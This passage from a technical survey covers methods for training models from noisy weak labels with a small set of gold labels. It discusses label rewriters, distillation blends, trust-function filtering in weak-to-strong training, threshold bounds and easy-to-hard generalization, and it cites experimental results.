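The most direct design trains the rewriter on examples that have both a gold label and a weak one. Veit, Alldrin and colleagues tested this design in *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision* (2017). They used Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs that an image classifier had tagged using 6,012 classes. About 27% of the tags were wrong. The trusted set was about 40,000 other photographs whose tags people had checked.

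The rewriter receives all of a photograph's tags, because tags are related, along with its visual features, because a tag like "coconut" can mean a drink, a fruit or a tree. Its output is a correction to each weak label:

new label = weak label + correction, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A correction of zero leaves the label alone, so the rewriter only has to learn where the weak labels are wrong. Two losses train the system:

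- The cleaning loss trains the rewriter. It is the sum of |new label − gold label| over the trusted photographs.
- The classification loss trains the student. It is the log loss against the gold labels on trusted photographs and against the new labels on all others.

The classification loss does not affect the rewriter. If it did, the two networks could agree perfectly by outputting zero for every class. Each batch contains nine weakly labeled photographs for every trusted one.

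The table gives average precision, in percent, which measures how well a student ranks true labels above false ones:

| Training after the weak labels | All tags together | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| Gold labels | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Gold and weak labels | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| Gold and rewritten labels | 87.7 | 62.4 |

Training further on gold labels alone lowered the average over classes, probably because many classes had few gold examples. However, this baseline trained only the student's last layer on the gold labels, so ordinary training on weak labels and then gold labels might have done better. Rewriting the labels helped most for classes in which 20% to 80% of the tags were wrong. When nearly all of a class's tags are wrong, the trusted set contains almost no true examples of that class for the model to learn from.

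### Blending in a model trained on gold labels

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, train a separate model on the gold labels and run it on the whole pool. If *y* is the weak label and *s* is this model's probability, the student trains on

new label = λy + (1 − λ)s.

This is the distillation method that overtook Gold Loss Correction in one experiment once there were enough gold labels.

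Let R_y and R_s be the average squared errors of the weak labels and of the gold-trained model. Li and colleagues assume that the two errors are independent and that the gold-trained model is nearly unbiased. The blend's error is then λ²R_y + (1 − λ)²R_s. It is lowest at

λ = R_s/(R_s + R_y),

where it equals R_yR_s/(R_y + R_s), which is less than either R_y or R_s.

These assumptions cannot quite hold when true labels are 0 or 1. Both sources can only underestimate the label of a correct answer and overestimate the label of an incorrect one, so their errors never offset each other. The best blend beats both sources if C, the average product of their errors, is smaller than both R_y and R_s. Otherwise, it only matches the better source.

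In the running example, the weak labels are wrong 20% of the time. Suppose a gold-trained model labels every answer 0 or 1 and is wrong 25% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of the weak model's, both are wrong on 5% of the answers, so C = 0.05. The formula sets λ to 0.56 and predicts an error of 0.11. The actual error is 0.14, which is still lower than the weak labels' 0.20 and the gold-trained model's 0.25. On the 35% of answers where the two disagree, the new label is 0.56 or 0.44, so the student learns little from them. If the gold-trained model is wrong on every answer that the weak model gets wrong, C is 0.20 and no blend beats the weak labels.

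Li and colleagues tested the method on photographs from Flickr, with labels inferred from titles and tags. These are the students' mean average precisions, in percent:

| Dataset | Gold only | Weak labels | Blend | All labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 44.0 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| Species, first set | 18.1 | 23.7 | 26.1 | 27.4 |
| Species, second set | 22.0 | 38.5 | 41.6 | – |
| Artifacts | 19.2 | 22.0 | 26.0 | – |

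The blend recovered most of the improvement that checking every label would have given. But the first two datasets had one gold label for every weak label and the others had one for every four, while the expert has one for every 49.

The rule they report using for λ is also backwards for their formula. It divides the gold-trained model's score by the sum of the two scores, so a better gold-trained model puts more weight on the weak labels. With the scores from the second species dataset, the weak labels would get a weight of only 0.36, although the model trained on them was far better. Unless the rule is a misprint, a better choice of λ might have improved the results.

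### Judging the rewriter by its student

*Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2021) uses the same nested optimization as learning weights, but to find the rewriter whose student has the lowest loss on the trusted set. The trusted examples therefore don't need weak labels.

The rewriter is a small network that takes the weak label and the features from the student's last layer and outputs a probability for each class. Training follows the same loop as Meta-Weight-Net. The program makes a trial update to the student using the rewritten labels, then adjusts the rewriter to reduce the trial student's loss on gold examples. The student's real update then uses labels from the adjusted rewriter and some of the gold examples.

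The main experiments use a trial of five student updates instead of one, and an approximation that avoids storing all five versions of the student.

For a student that trains only a final layer, the adjustment of the rewriter is again a vote among similar trusted examples. It pushes the new label for an answer with features *x* up or down in proportion to

the average over trusted answers of (yⱼ − pⱼ)(x · xⱼ),

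where yⱼ is the gold label and pⱼ is the student's probability. Take the earlier proof that resembles three bad trusted proofs and one good one, with the student at 0.5 on all of them. The vote is negative, so the new label moves toward "incorrect". This vote also fades as the student fits the trusted set, so the rewriter may stop improving for the same reason that learned weights do.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over two kinds of simulated noise and ten noise levels:

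| Dataset | Gold labels per class | Meta-Weight-Net | Gold Loss Correction | Meta Label Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| News topics | 100 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| Yahoo questions | 100 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 73.7 |

On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, Meta Label Correction reached 75.8% and the other two methods reached 73.7%. But Hendrycks and colleagues reported 80.7% for Gold Loss Correction on the same dataset with a different network and training schedule, so the ranking may depend on the implementation. Zheng and colleagues also did not compare these methods with gold-only or weak-then-gold training. In the comparison of simple baselines described earlier, gold-only training reached 87.5% on a four-class news task with 50 gold labels per class.

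Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) return to training the rewriter directly on gold labels in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*. Their gold examples lack weak labels, so they train a second output layer on the student to predict the label the weak source would have given. The rewriter has only two layers and trains on 80% of the gold labels. Because the rewriter from any one round may be poor, the student trains on a weighted average of the original weak label and the rewriter's outputs from every round so far. They use the other 20% of the gold labels to set the weights.

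This safeguard matters most when gold labels are scarce. On CIFAR-100 with ten gold labels per class, using only the latest rewritten labels lowered accuracy by 5 to 22 points. With 50 per class, the drop was less than 4 points. The rewriter also needs the student's internal features as input. With 60% uniform noise and 50 gold labels per class, accuracy was 50.7% with those features and 28.3% when the rewriter received only the student's final probabilities.

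On Clothing1M, Lin and colleagues reached 80.2% accuracy with all 50,000 gold labels and 78.2% with a tenth of them. Patrini and colleagues had reached 80.4% years earlier by fine-tuning a corrected network on all the gold labels.

### What a rewriter can learn from 80 errors

The expert's 400 answers have both kinds of label, so the expert can train a rewriter on them directly. A rewriter that receives only the weak label and whether the answer is easy or hard can at best reproduce the soft labels from Platt scaling within each half. It lowers the label to 0.64 for hard answers that passed, but no label crosses 0.5, so it never reverses a verdict.

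The label for hard answers marked "correct" would drop to 0.64 with squared error or log loss, but would stay at 1 with the absolute error that Veit and colleagues used. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 1 here because most of these answers really are correct.

The rewriter can reverse a label only if it has evidence from the answer itself, such as features that reveal the subtle algebra slip. A rewriter that always detected the slip could reverse 2,205 wrong labels among the unchecked answers, which would raise label accuracy from 80% to 91%.

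But the expert has few errors to train the rewriter on, only 80 among the 400 checked answers. The 240 labels reserved for fitting include about 48 of these errors, of which only about 27 are passed answers with the slip. The 192 or so correct labels show only what to leave alone. A large network could easily separate 27 answers from the rest by some accidental feature, so the expert needs either a very small rewriter on top of good features or a model that can already recognize algebra mistakes.

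### Language models as rewriters

A language model may need fewer gold examples because it can already do much of the task. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a clean tenth of the training data to correct several noisy labels at once, so that the model could compare the examples.

Larger models can use gold examples placed in the prompt. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 100 human-labeled sentences and had it mark the names in 2,000 others. The model then revised the half it was least confident about. In the most thorough version, it used three further prompts to check for false detections, missed names and wrong types. A small BERT model trained on the resulting labels scored more than 5 F1 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 prompted with the same 100 examples.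 That gain includes the benefit of training on 2,000 sentences, so it does not measure the effect of revision alone.

Showing a model its past mistakes can make its labels worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, put eight examples in the prompt, each with a text, the model's first label and the true label. The model then had to correct its first label for a new text. Across 17 datasets and four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, this never beat ordinary prompting with the same texts and true labels, and it did worse as more of the first labels shown were wrong. A prompt in which every first label is wrong may teach the model to change labels even when they are right. The expert should therefore also try a prompt that leaves out the weak labels and asks for a label from scratch.

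Better labels alone can improve a student model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a frontier model to relabel a standard corpus for deciding which meaning a word has in context. Three older systems retrained on the new labels gained several points on test sets that kept their original labels.

Later training on gold labels can remove most of this advantage. *khammoon* (2026) describes a program that splits Thai text into its smallest meaningful units. Two rounds of correction to a language model's labels raised the program's F1 from 97.7% to 99.6%. After further training on human labels, the program scored about 99.7% whichever version of the language model's labels it had trained on first. Mixing the corrected labels into this second stage still helped preserve patterns that the human-labeled set lacked.

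### Errors fixed and errors introduced

A rewriter can also spoil correct labels. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, from the harm rate, the share of right answers that it breaks. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) makes the same distinction. If A is the accuracy before revision,

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate.

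When 80% of the weak labels are correct, rewriting them helps only if the harm rate is less than a quarter of the recovery rate. When 95% are correct, the harm rate must be less than a nineteenth of the recovery rate.

Suppose the expert's rewriter reverses the labels on 80% of the passed answers that contain the slip, but also on 10% of the correct hard answers that passed. Among 400 answers, it fixes 36 labels and breaks 9, raising label accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. If it reversed the labels on 40% of those correct answers, it would break 36, and accuracy would not change.

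The number of labels a method changes does not show how many it corrected. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) checked 4,787 label changes made by a correction method that used no gold labels. About 57% of the changes replaced a wrong label with the correct one, 23% replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another.

A model that rewrites labels without the original evidence can damage correct ones. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own speech transcripts, without giving it gold examples. When given only the text, it introduced errors into 13 to 32% of the already correct transcripts, for example by changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When also given the recording, it introduced errors into 1 to 3%. The instructions differed between the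 two conditions, so the recording may not explain the whole difference. Voxtral, which seldom edited its own drafts when given only the text, did not show the same pattern.

The expert can estimate both rates by running the finished rewriter on the 100 test answers, which must not have been used to train it. With the rates assumed above, it would fix about nine labels and break about two. The net gain of 7 points would have a standard error of about 3 points, and an estimate of the harm rate based on two broken labels would be very rough.

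## Predicting which weak labels are right in weak-to-strong training

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter weak labels with a trust function, a small network trained on gold labels to tell which weak labels are right. Filtering doesn't require a model to find the right answer, as rewriting a label would.

### How a trust function works

At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. The trust function takes the weak model's hidden state as its input. The method has five steps:

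1. Run the weak model on questions with gold labels, and save the hidden state from its last layer at the final token of each answer.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the gold label.
3. Train a small network to predict that mark from the hidden state. Its output is a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. Run the weak model on the unlabeled pool, and score each of its answers.
5. Keep the answers with the highest scores, and train the student on them in the usual way.

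The weak model has to process the pool anyway to label it, so scoring adds little to the cost.

The choice of hidden state matters a great deal. A common measure of a score's quality is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On chess puzzles, the AUC was 0.96 with the last layer at the end of the answer, but 0.77 with either the first layer or an average over the answer's tokens. It was 0.74 at the end of the question, before the weak model had answered. That part of the signal probably reflects mostly the question's difficulty.

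### General knowledge

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on gold-labeled questions from MMLU and applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set, the students trained on at most 2,000 labels. These are two students' average accuracies, in percent:

| Training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
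| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| The same, with five worked examples in the weak model's prompt | 77.9 | 86.5 |
| Weak labels on which two weak models agree | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Weak labels preferred by a public reward model | 78.4 | 86.1 |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Gold labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Trusted labels gave OLMo2-13B 96% of the improvement it got from gold labels, compared with 12% for random weak labels. Of the eight students, five did about as well with trusted labels as with gold ones, one did significantly better, and two did significantly worse.

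The fourth row may be the most useful for someone with few gold labels. Putting five examples in the weak model's prompt and keeping its most confident answers came within 0.6 points of the trust function for all five Qwen3 students. For OLMo2-13B, the trust function was 3 points better.

The averages also combine very different results across question sets. Nearly 80% of OLMo2-13B's gain over random weak labels came from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Random weak labels lowered the model's accuracy on these questions from 65.4% to 54.2%, while trusted labels raised it to 78.8%.

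That result is open to some doubt. The trust function's AUC was at least 0.996 on OpenBookQA and on both parts of ARC, another set of science questions, but only 0.69 to 0.85 on the other two sets, SciQ and SocialIQA. MMLU's auxiliary training set, the only part of MMLU with about 100,000 questions, includes training questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. Unless the researchers removed these, the network had learned from gold labels on some of the questions it was scoring.

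SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore a fairer test. Averaged over the eight students and these two sets, trusted labels beat random weak labels by 1.3 points, and gold labels beat random weak labels by 1.4. The filter still recovered nearly all of the gap between random weak labels and gold labels, but the gap was small.

### Mathematics and chess

In mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on MATH, filtered the weak model's answers to olympiad problems, and tested the students on AIME. They trained the students by reinforcement learning, using the weak model's answers in place of the correct ones. Qwen models can improve even with meaningless rewards. To rule out this explanation, the researchers also trained a Llama student with a Gemma supervisor and tested the student on MATH problems.

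For chess, the network learned from puzzles of the same kind as those it scored, and the students trained on 50,000 puzzles. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Task and student | Weak supervisor | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
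| Chess, OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On AIME, trusted labels recovered 89 to 92% of the improvement from gold labels, but random weak labels already recovered 72 to 85%. Only about 69% of the trusted labels were right. The benefit of filtering is clearer for the Llama student, which scored 45.8% before training, so random weak labels made it worse, while trusted labels raised its score by more than 5 points.

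On chess, Qwen3 students recovered between 98% and 110%, while OLMo2-13B recovered 76%. Even the 76% overstates how much the filter helped, because the students start at zero and random weak labels already recover 70%, so the filter closed only a fifth of the gap between random weak labels and gold ones. Label errors can't explain most of the difference between the two families, since 93% of the trusted labels were right for OLMo2 and 95% for Qwen3.

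Some students did better with trusted labels than with gold ones, which is possible because the two groups trained on different puzzles. Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% with the trusted weak labels, 43.6% with gold labels on the same puzzles, and 39.9% with gold labels on random puzzles. Most of its advantage therefore came from which puzzles the filter chose. Many of the supposedly wrong labels were also good moves, as a chess engine found that about two-thirds of them led to a forced win by checkmate.

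Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each trained student as the supervisor for the next larger one. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. A chain without filtering reached 39.1%.

### The preference for easy examples

A weak model is more often right on easy questions, so a filter tends to keep those. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, the trust function kept 239 of the 335 easiest olympiad problems but only 51 of the 1,847 in the two hardest bands. The trust function was also least reliable on the hardest problems, where the weak model is wrong most often. Only about 20% of the labels it kept there were right, compared with about 80% on the easiest problems.

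The filter might help simply by giving students easier material. To test this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random chess puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the trusted ones:

| Student | Random puzzles | Random, matched for difficulty | Trusted puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 |

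Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain and about a third of the 4-billion-parameter student's gain. They made the two largest students slightly worse, so those students must have benefited from something else about the trusted puzzles.

Losing hard examples could still matter if the student has to handle hard cases later. In synthetic tests, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) found that adding examples with only easy patterns did not improve the student on examples with only hard patterns.

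One way to limit the problem is to keep labels with different levels of agreement. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) filters labels for the individual steps of a model's reasoning about biology. It has no expert-checked steps, but its weak supervisors see the true final answers. It sorts the steps into four groups by whether the supervisors agree on the step itself and whether they agree on similar steps. Steps with full agreement are often trivial, so the method aims for equal numbers from all four groups. Unlike agreement, a trust function can learn to detect a mistake that all the supervisors share, if the gold labels include enough examples of it.

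In the running example, removing the least reliable labels first would leave hard answers with mostly "incorrect" labels, as with learned weights. The expert could avoid this by ranking the labels separately within each combination of verdict and difficulty. This imbalance is less of a concern with multiple-choice questions, where the meaning of "B" changes from question to question.

### How many gold labels it takes

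Uzunoğlu and colleagues varied the number of gold-labeled chess puzzles used to train the network. The last column below translates their results to the running example. It gives the share of right labels in the more trusted half of the pool, assuming that the scores of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width:

| Gold labels for the network | AUC | Right labels in the top half |
|---|---|---|
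| 100 | 0.76 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 0.96 | 99% |

With 240 gold labels for fitting, the expert might therefore raise the accuracy of the training labels from 80% to about 93%, but would discard half the pool. This estimate assumes that a weak model's hidden states reveal mistakes in judging answers as clearly as they reveal bad chess moves. The network would also have only about 48 wrong labels to learn from.

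The main experiments used many more gold labels. The MMLU training questions alone had about 100,000, while the gold-trained students used at most 2,000 for each question set. Using so many can still make sense if the 100,000 labels already exist and the 2,000 would have to be bought. In chess, the weak supervisors also needed 10,000 gold puzzles before they could reliably produce moves.

With so many gold labels, one could instead train the student on them directly, as in the gold-only baseline. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test this for general knowledge or mathematics, where the gold-trained students learned from the target questions rather than the data used to train the trust function. Chess comes closer to this comparison because the target puzzles are of the same kind as those used to train the trust function. If the network learned from about 50,000 gold puzzles, as in the last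 row of the table, then the students trained on 50,000 gold puzzles used roughly the same number of gold labels. In that comparison, most Qwen3 students did better with the trust function than with gold labels alone, but the larger OLMo2 students did much worse with it.

Filtering may be more useful when there are fewer gold labels. A Qwen3-4B student trained on 1,000 gold puzzles solved only 1.6% of the test puzzles, while a trust function trained on the same number of gold labels reached an AUC of 0.84. But nobody trained a student on the labels chosen by that weaker trust function, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

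Gold labels from another dataset help filter weak labels only if the task has the same format. A trust function trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.92 on the five other sets of multiple-choice questions, though MMLU's overlap with ARC and OpenBookQA probably inflates this figure. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on the same questions, barely better than guessing.

### Choosing a threshold

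In the main experiments, the researchers chose how many labels to keep using information that a real user would lack. For general knowledge and mathematics, they used gold labels from the pool to count the correct weak labels, then set the number to keep based on that count.

They also propose a rule that uses a separate sample of gold labels from the pool. For each possible threshold on the trust score, count the labels in the sample that score above it, and find the share of them that are wrong. Then add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed average is likely to fall from the true one:

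upper bound = observed error rate + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where *n* is the number of labels above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The rule picks the lowest threshold whose upper bound is within the target error rate.

In the chess test, the sample had 3,000 gold labels, and the target error rate and δ were both 10%. A threshold that keeps 474 of the 3,000 labels has a margin of √(2.30/948), or 4.9 points, so the observed error rate among those 474 must be no more than 5.1%. The rule chose a threshold that kept about that share of labels. It kept 16% of the pool, and fewer than 10% of those labels were wrong.

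The guarantee holds for a threshold chosen in advance. If someone tries 3,000 thresholds and picks the lowest one that passes, that threshold may have passed by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. The margin for 474 labels then grows to 10.4 points, so the threshold would fail even with no observed errors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that no threshold could pass after this correction, and they reported their result without it.

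Trying fewer thresholds reduces the problem. With 100 thresholds, the margin is 8.5 points. Choosing the threshold on one half of the gold labels and calculating the bound on the other half removes the need for a correction.

The expert has far fewer labels for this purpose. If a threshold keeps 30 of the 60 gold labels reserved for selection, the Hoeffding margin is 19.6 points, so the rule could never certify an error rate of 10%. An exact binomial bound is tighter when errors are rare. With no errors among the 30, its upper limit is 7.4%, but one error would raise it above 12%.

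### Asking whether the student already knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses gold labels to predict when the strong model is right, rather than when the weak model is. The strong model answers questions from ARC, its answers are marked against the gold labels, and it is then trained to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. On the weakly labeled pool, the strong model trains on its own answer if the predicted probability that it is correct is above 80%, and on the weak label otherwise.

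They also adjust the remaining weak labels slightly toward the labels of similar questions. Each new label is 90% the original and 10% a weighted average of the labels of other questions in the batch. If the weak label gives an answer a 0.6 chance of being correct and the average is 0.2, the new label is 0.56.

The researchers used Qwen-14B as the student and Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor on three sets of questions converted to a yes-or-no format. Accuracies are in percent:

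| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Student, weak labels only | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Student, best of five other loss functions | 89.6 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Student, label smoothing but no selection | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Student, full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Student, gold labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The full method recovered 71%, 41% and 45% of the performance gap. The best competing loss functions, which need no extra gold labels, were within 1 point of it on every dataset. Smoothing without the gold-trained classifier provided most of the gain over plain weak labels on SciQ but none on CosmosQA, where the classifier was essential. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the full method recovered 65%, 15% and 35%.

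How well the classifier transferred again depended on the task. When trained on ARC, it had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUC was only 0.48, so using it to select labels for such problems would be no better than selecting at random. A classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached only 0.69.

Lang and colleagues trained one student on the weak labels while also training it to predict its own knowledge of ARC, but did not use those predictions to select labels. That student was 0.6 to 1.6 points less accurate than one trained with the full method. They did not train a student on the ARC answers themselves, so it remains unclear whether selection is the best use of those gold labels.

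### Spending the gold labels on better supervisors

The gold labels can also go into improving the weak supervisor. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, train up to five weak models in sequence on the same gold-labeled questions. Each new model concentrates on the words that earlier models got wrong, as in boosting, a classic way to combine simple classifiers. The models then write the weak labels together, each with a weight of

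log((1 − ε)/ε) − log((1 − ε₀)/ε₀),

where ε is the model's error rate on the reweighted words and ε₀ is the error rate before fine-tuning. If ε₀ is 50%, a model with an error rate of 20% gets a weight of 1.39, one with 40% gets 0.41, and one that has not improved gets zero.

Agrawal and colleagues split each dataset in half. The weak models, each with 3 billion parameters, learned from the gold half and labeled the other. The student, with 7 billion, trained on both halves. Unlike the two previous studies, this one includes a student trained only on the supervisors' gold labels:

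| | ARC | Quartz | Math-mc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model | 54.0 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Ensemble of weak models | 57.0 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Student, gold half only | 56.0 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Student, gold half and one model's labels | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Student, gold half and the ensemble's labels | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Student, gold labels in place of weak ones | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

Adding labels from a single weak model improved the student by at most 1.5 points over training on the gold half alone, and did not improve it on Math-mc. Adding the ensemble's labels improved it by 2.1 to 4.6 points, bringing it within a point of the gold-trained student. When the gold half held the easier questions and the test used harder ones, the ensemble's labels added 1.3 points on ARC and 3.2 on Quartz.

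This works only if the weak models have learned something. On Quartz, where each question has two options, Pythia models with 70 million parameters were right about 50% of the time, and combining several of them did not improve accuracy. Combining models without boosting did not help much. Five of the 3-billion-parameter models, weighted equally, scored 76.0% on Quartz, 5 points below a single one.

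Half of a dataset is also a large trusted set, with one gold label for every weak one. The expert could not train a sequence of good weak models on 240 examples.

### Transition matrices and learned weights on language benchmarks

None of these studies compares its method with Gold Loss Correction or Meta-Weight-Net. No published study seems to have tested either a transition matrix estimated from gold labels or learned example weights on the standard weak-to-strong language tasks. The closest test of a transition matrix is by Hendrycks and colleagues, who used image classifiers as the weak source.

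Some related work uses language models without a weak supervisor. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) extends forward correction to next-word prediction, using a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, too many to estimate from a small trusted set without further assumptions. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) includes a transition matrix among its methods for classifying sentences by difficulty, but estimates it from examples that an algorithm flagged as noisy.

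The closest test of learned weights is *GradAlign* (2026), which selects problems for reinforcement learning. Like the method of Ren and colleagues, it favors training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as a trusted set's. It outperformed its baselines with as few as 10 trusted problems, and the tests included noisy rewards. Training directly on the trusted problems led to overfitting. These results suggest that gradient matching can work for language models with very few gold labels, although the noise did not come from a weaker model's judgments.

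A transition matrix may help little on many weak-to-strong benchmarks, several of which are yes-or-no tasks with balanced classes. If the weak model also mislabels both classes at the same rate, an uncorrected student already has the right threshold of one half. With unlimited data, forward correction would then make the student more confident without changing its predicted labels.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The standard setup already provides weak labels and plenty of gold ones, so a researcher could hide all but 400 of the gold labels and give the same 400 to each method. The comparison should include weak-then-gold training, which none of the three main studies in this section tested.

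## Trusted labels on easy cases, weak labels on hard ones

The expert in the running example can check a two-line calculation in a minute, but a two-page proof may take an hour, and the verdict may still be wrong. If money is short, all 400 gold labels may end up on easy answers. Public datasets have the same imbalance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,143 high-school questions but only 603 college questions in the science and mathematics subjects it takes from MMLU.

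Gold labels on easy cases might help with hard ones in three ways. The student may learn a skill from easy examples that transfers to hard ones. A judge trained to recognize correct easy answers may recognize correct hard answers too. And the expert may assume that the weak supervisor makes errors at the same rate on both. The evidence on skills and judges is mixed but often encouraging, while the assumption about error rates is much more dangerous.

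### Skills learned from easy examples

Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. These measures often disagreed about which questions were hard. For each one, the researchers compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. Their yardstick was

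supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained).

With eight or ten easy examples in its prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model recovered 70 to 100% of the gap on every human measure of difficulty. Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the examples must have drawn out knowledge it already had from pretraining.

Easy labels can even be the better choice for training. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On college questions, a linear probe of the model's internal activations did better with easy labels once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. When the labels were equally clean but hard ones cost twice as much, easy labels were the better use of the same budget more often than not. The weak model in the running example is wrong on 30% of hard answers,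 mostly in one direction, so the case for clean easy labels may be stronger in that example.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were much less optimistic. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

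P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of getting it right. Researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighboring levels and less as the gap widened, and some models ended up worse than before training.

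The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training, while Hase and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training on hard questions a model could get by training on easy ones. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on questions of any difficulty, so there was little gain for easy questions to recover. They also trained on as few as 76 questions and started from instruction-tuned models.

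How hard a question is for people was also a poor guide to how hard it is for models. On MATH, the correlation between the two was 0.56 when human difficulty was measured by answer length, but −0.08 when it was measured by the number of reasoning steps. A trusted set of questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for the student, which would help it learn a wider range of skills.

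### Harder problems in reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, and recent experiments have had mixed results on whether easy problems are enough for this kind of training. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easier planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) suggests that plain fine-tuning fails when the training examples contain only answers. Models trained that way did much worse on harder puzzles, while models also trained on the reasoning steps transferred better.

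*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used computer-generated mathematics problems to control the difficulty. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the two easiest levels and tested on harder problems of the same type. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, training raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10% but left level 5 at 3%. Extending the training to level 4 didn't raise accuracy on level 5 either.

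Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems can also be worse than training on hard problems alone. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on 256 easy and 256 hard problems at first solved hard problems faster than one trained only on the hard set, but its progress soon stopped at a lower level. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), by contrast, models failed on complex problems when their training included no simple ones. Models in that paper could solve problems more complex than any they had trained on, unless all their training problems were very simple.

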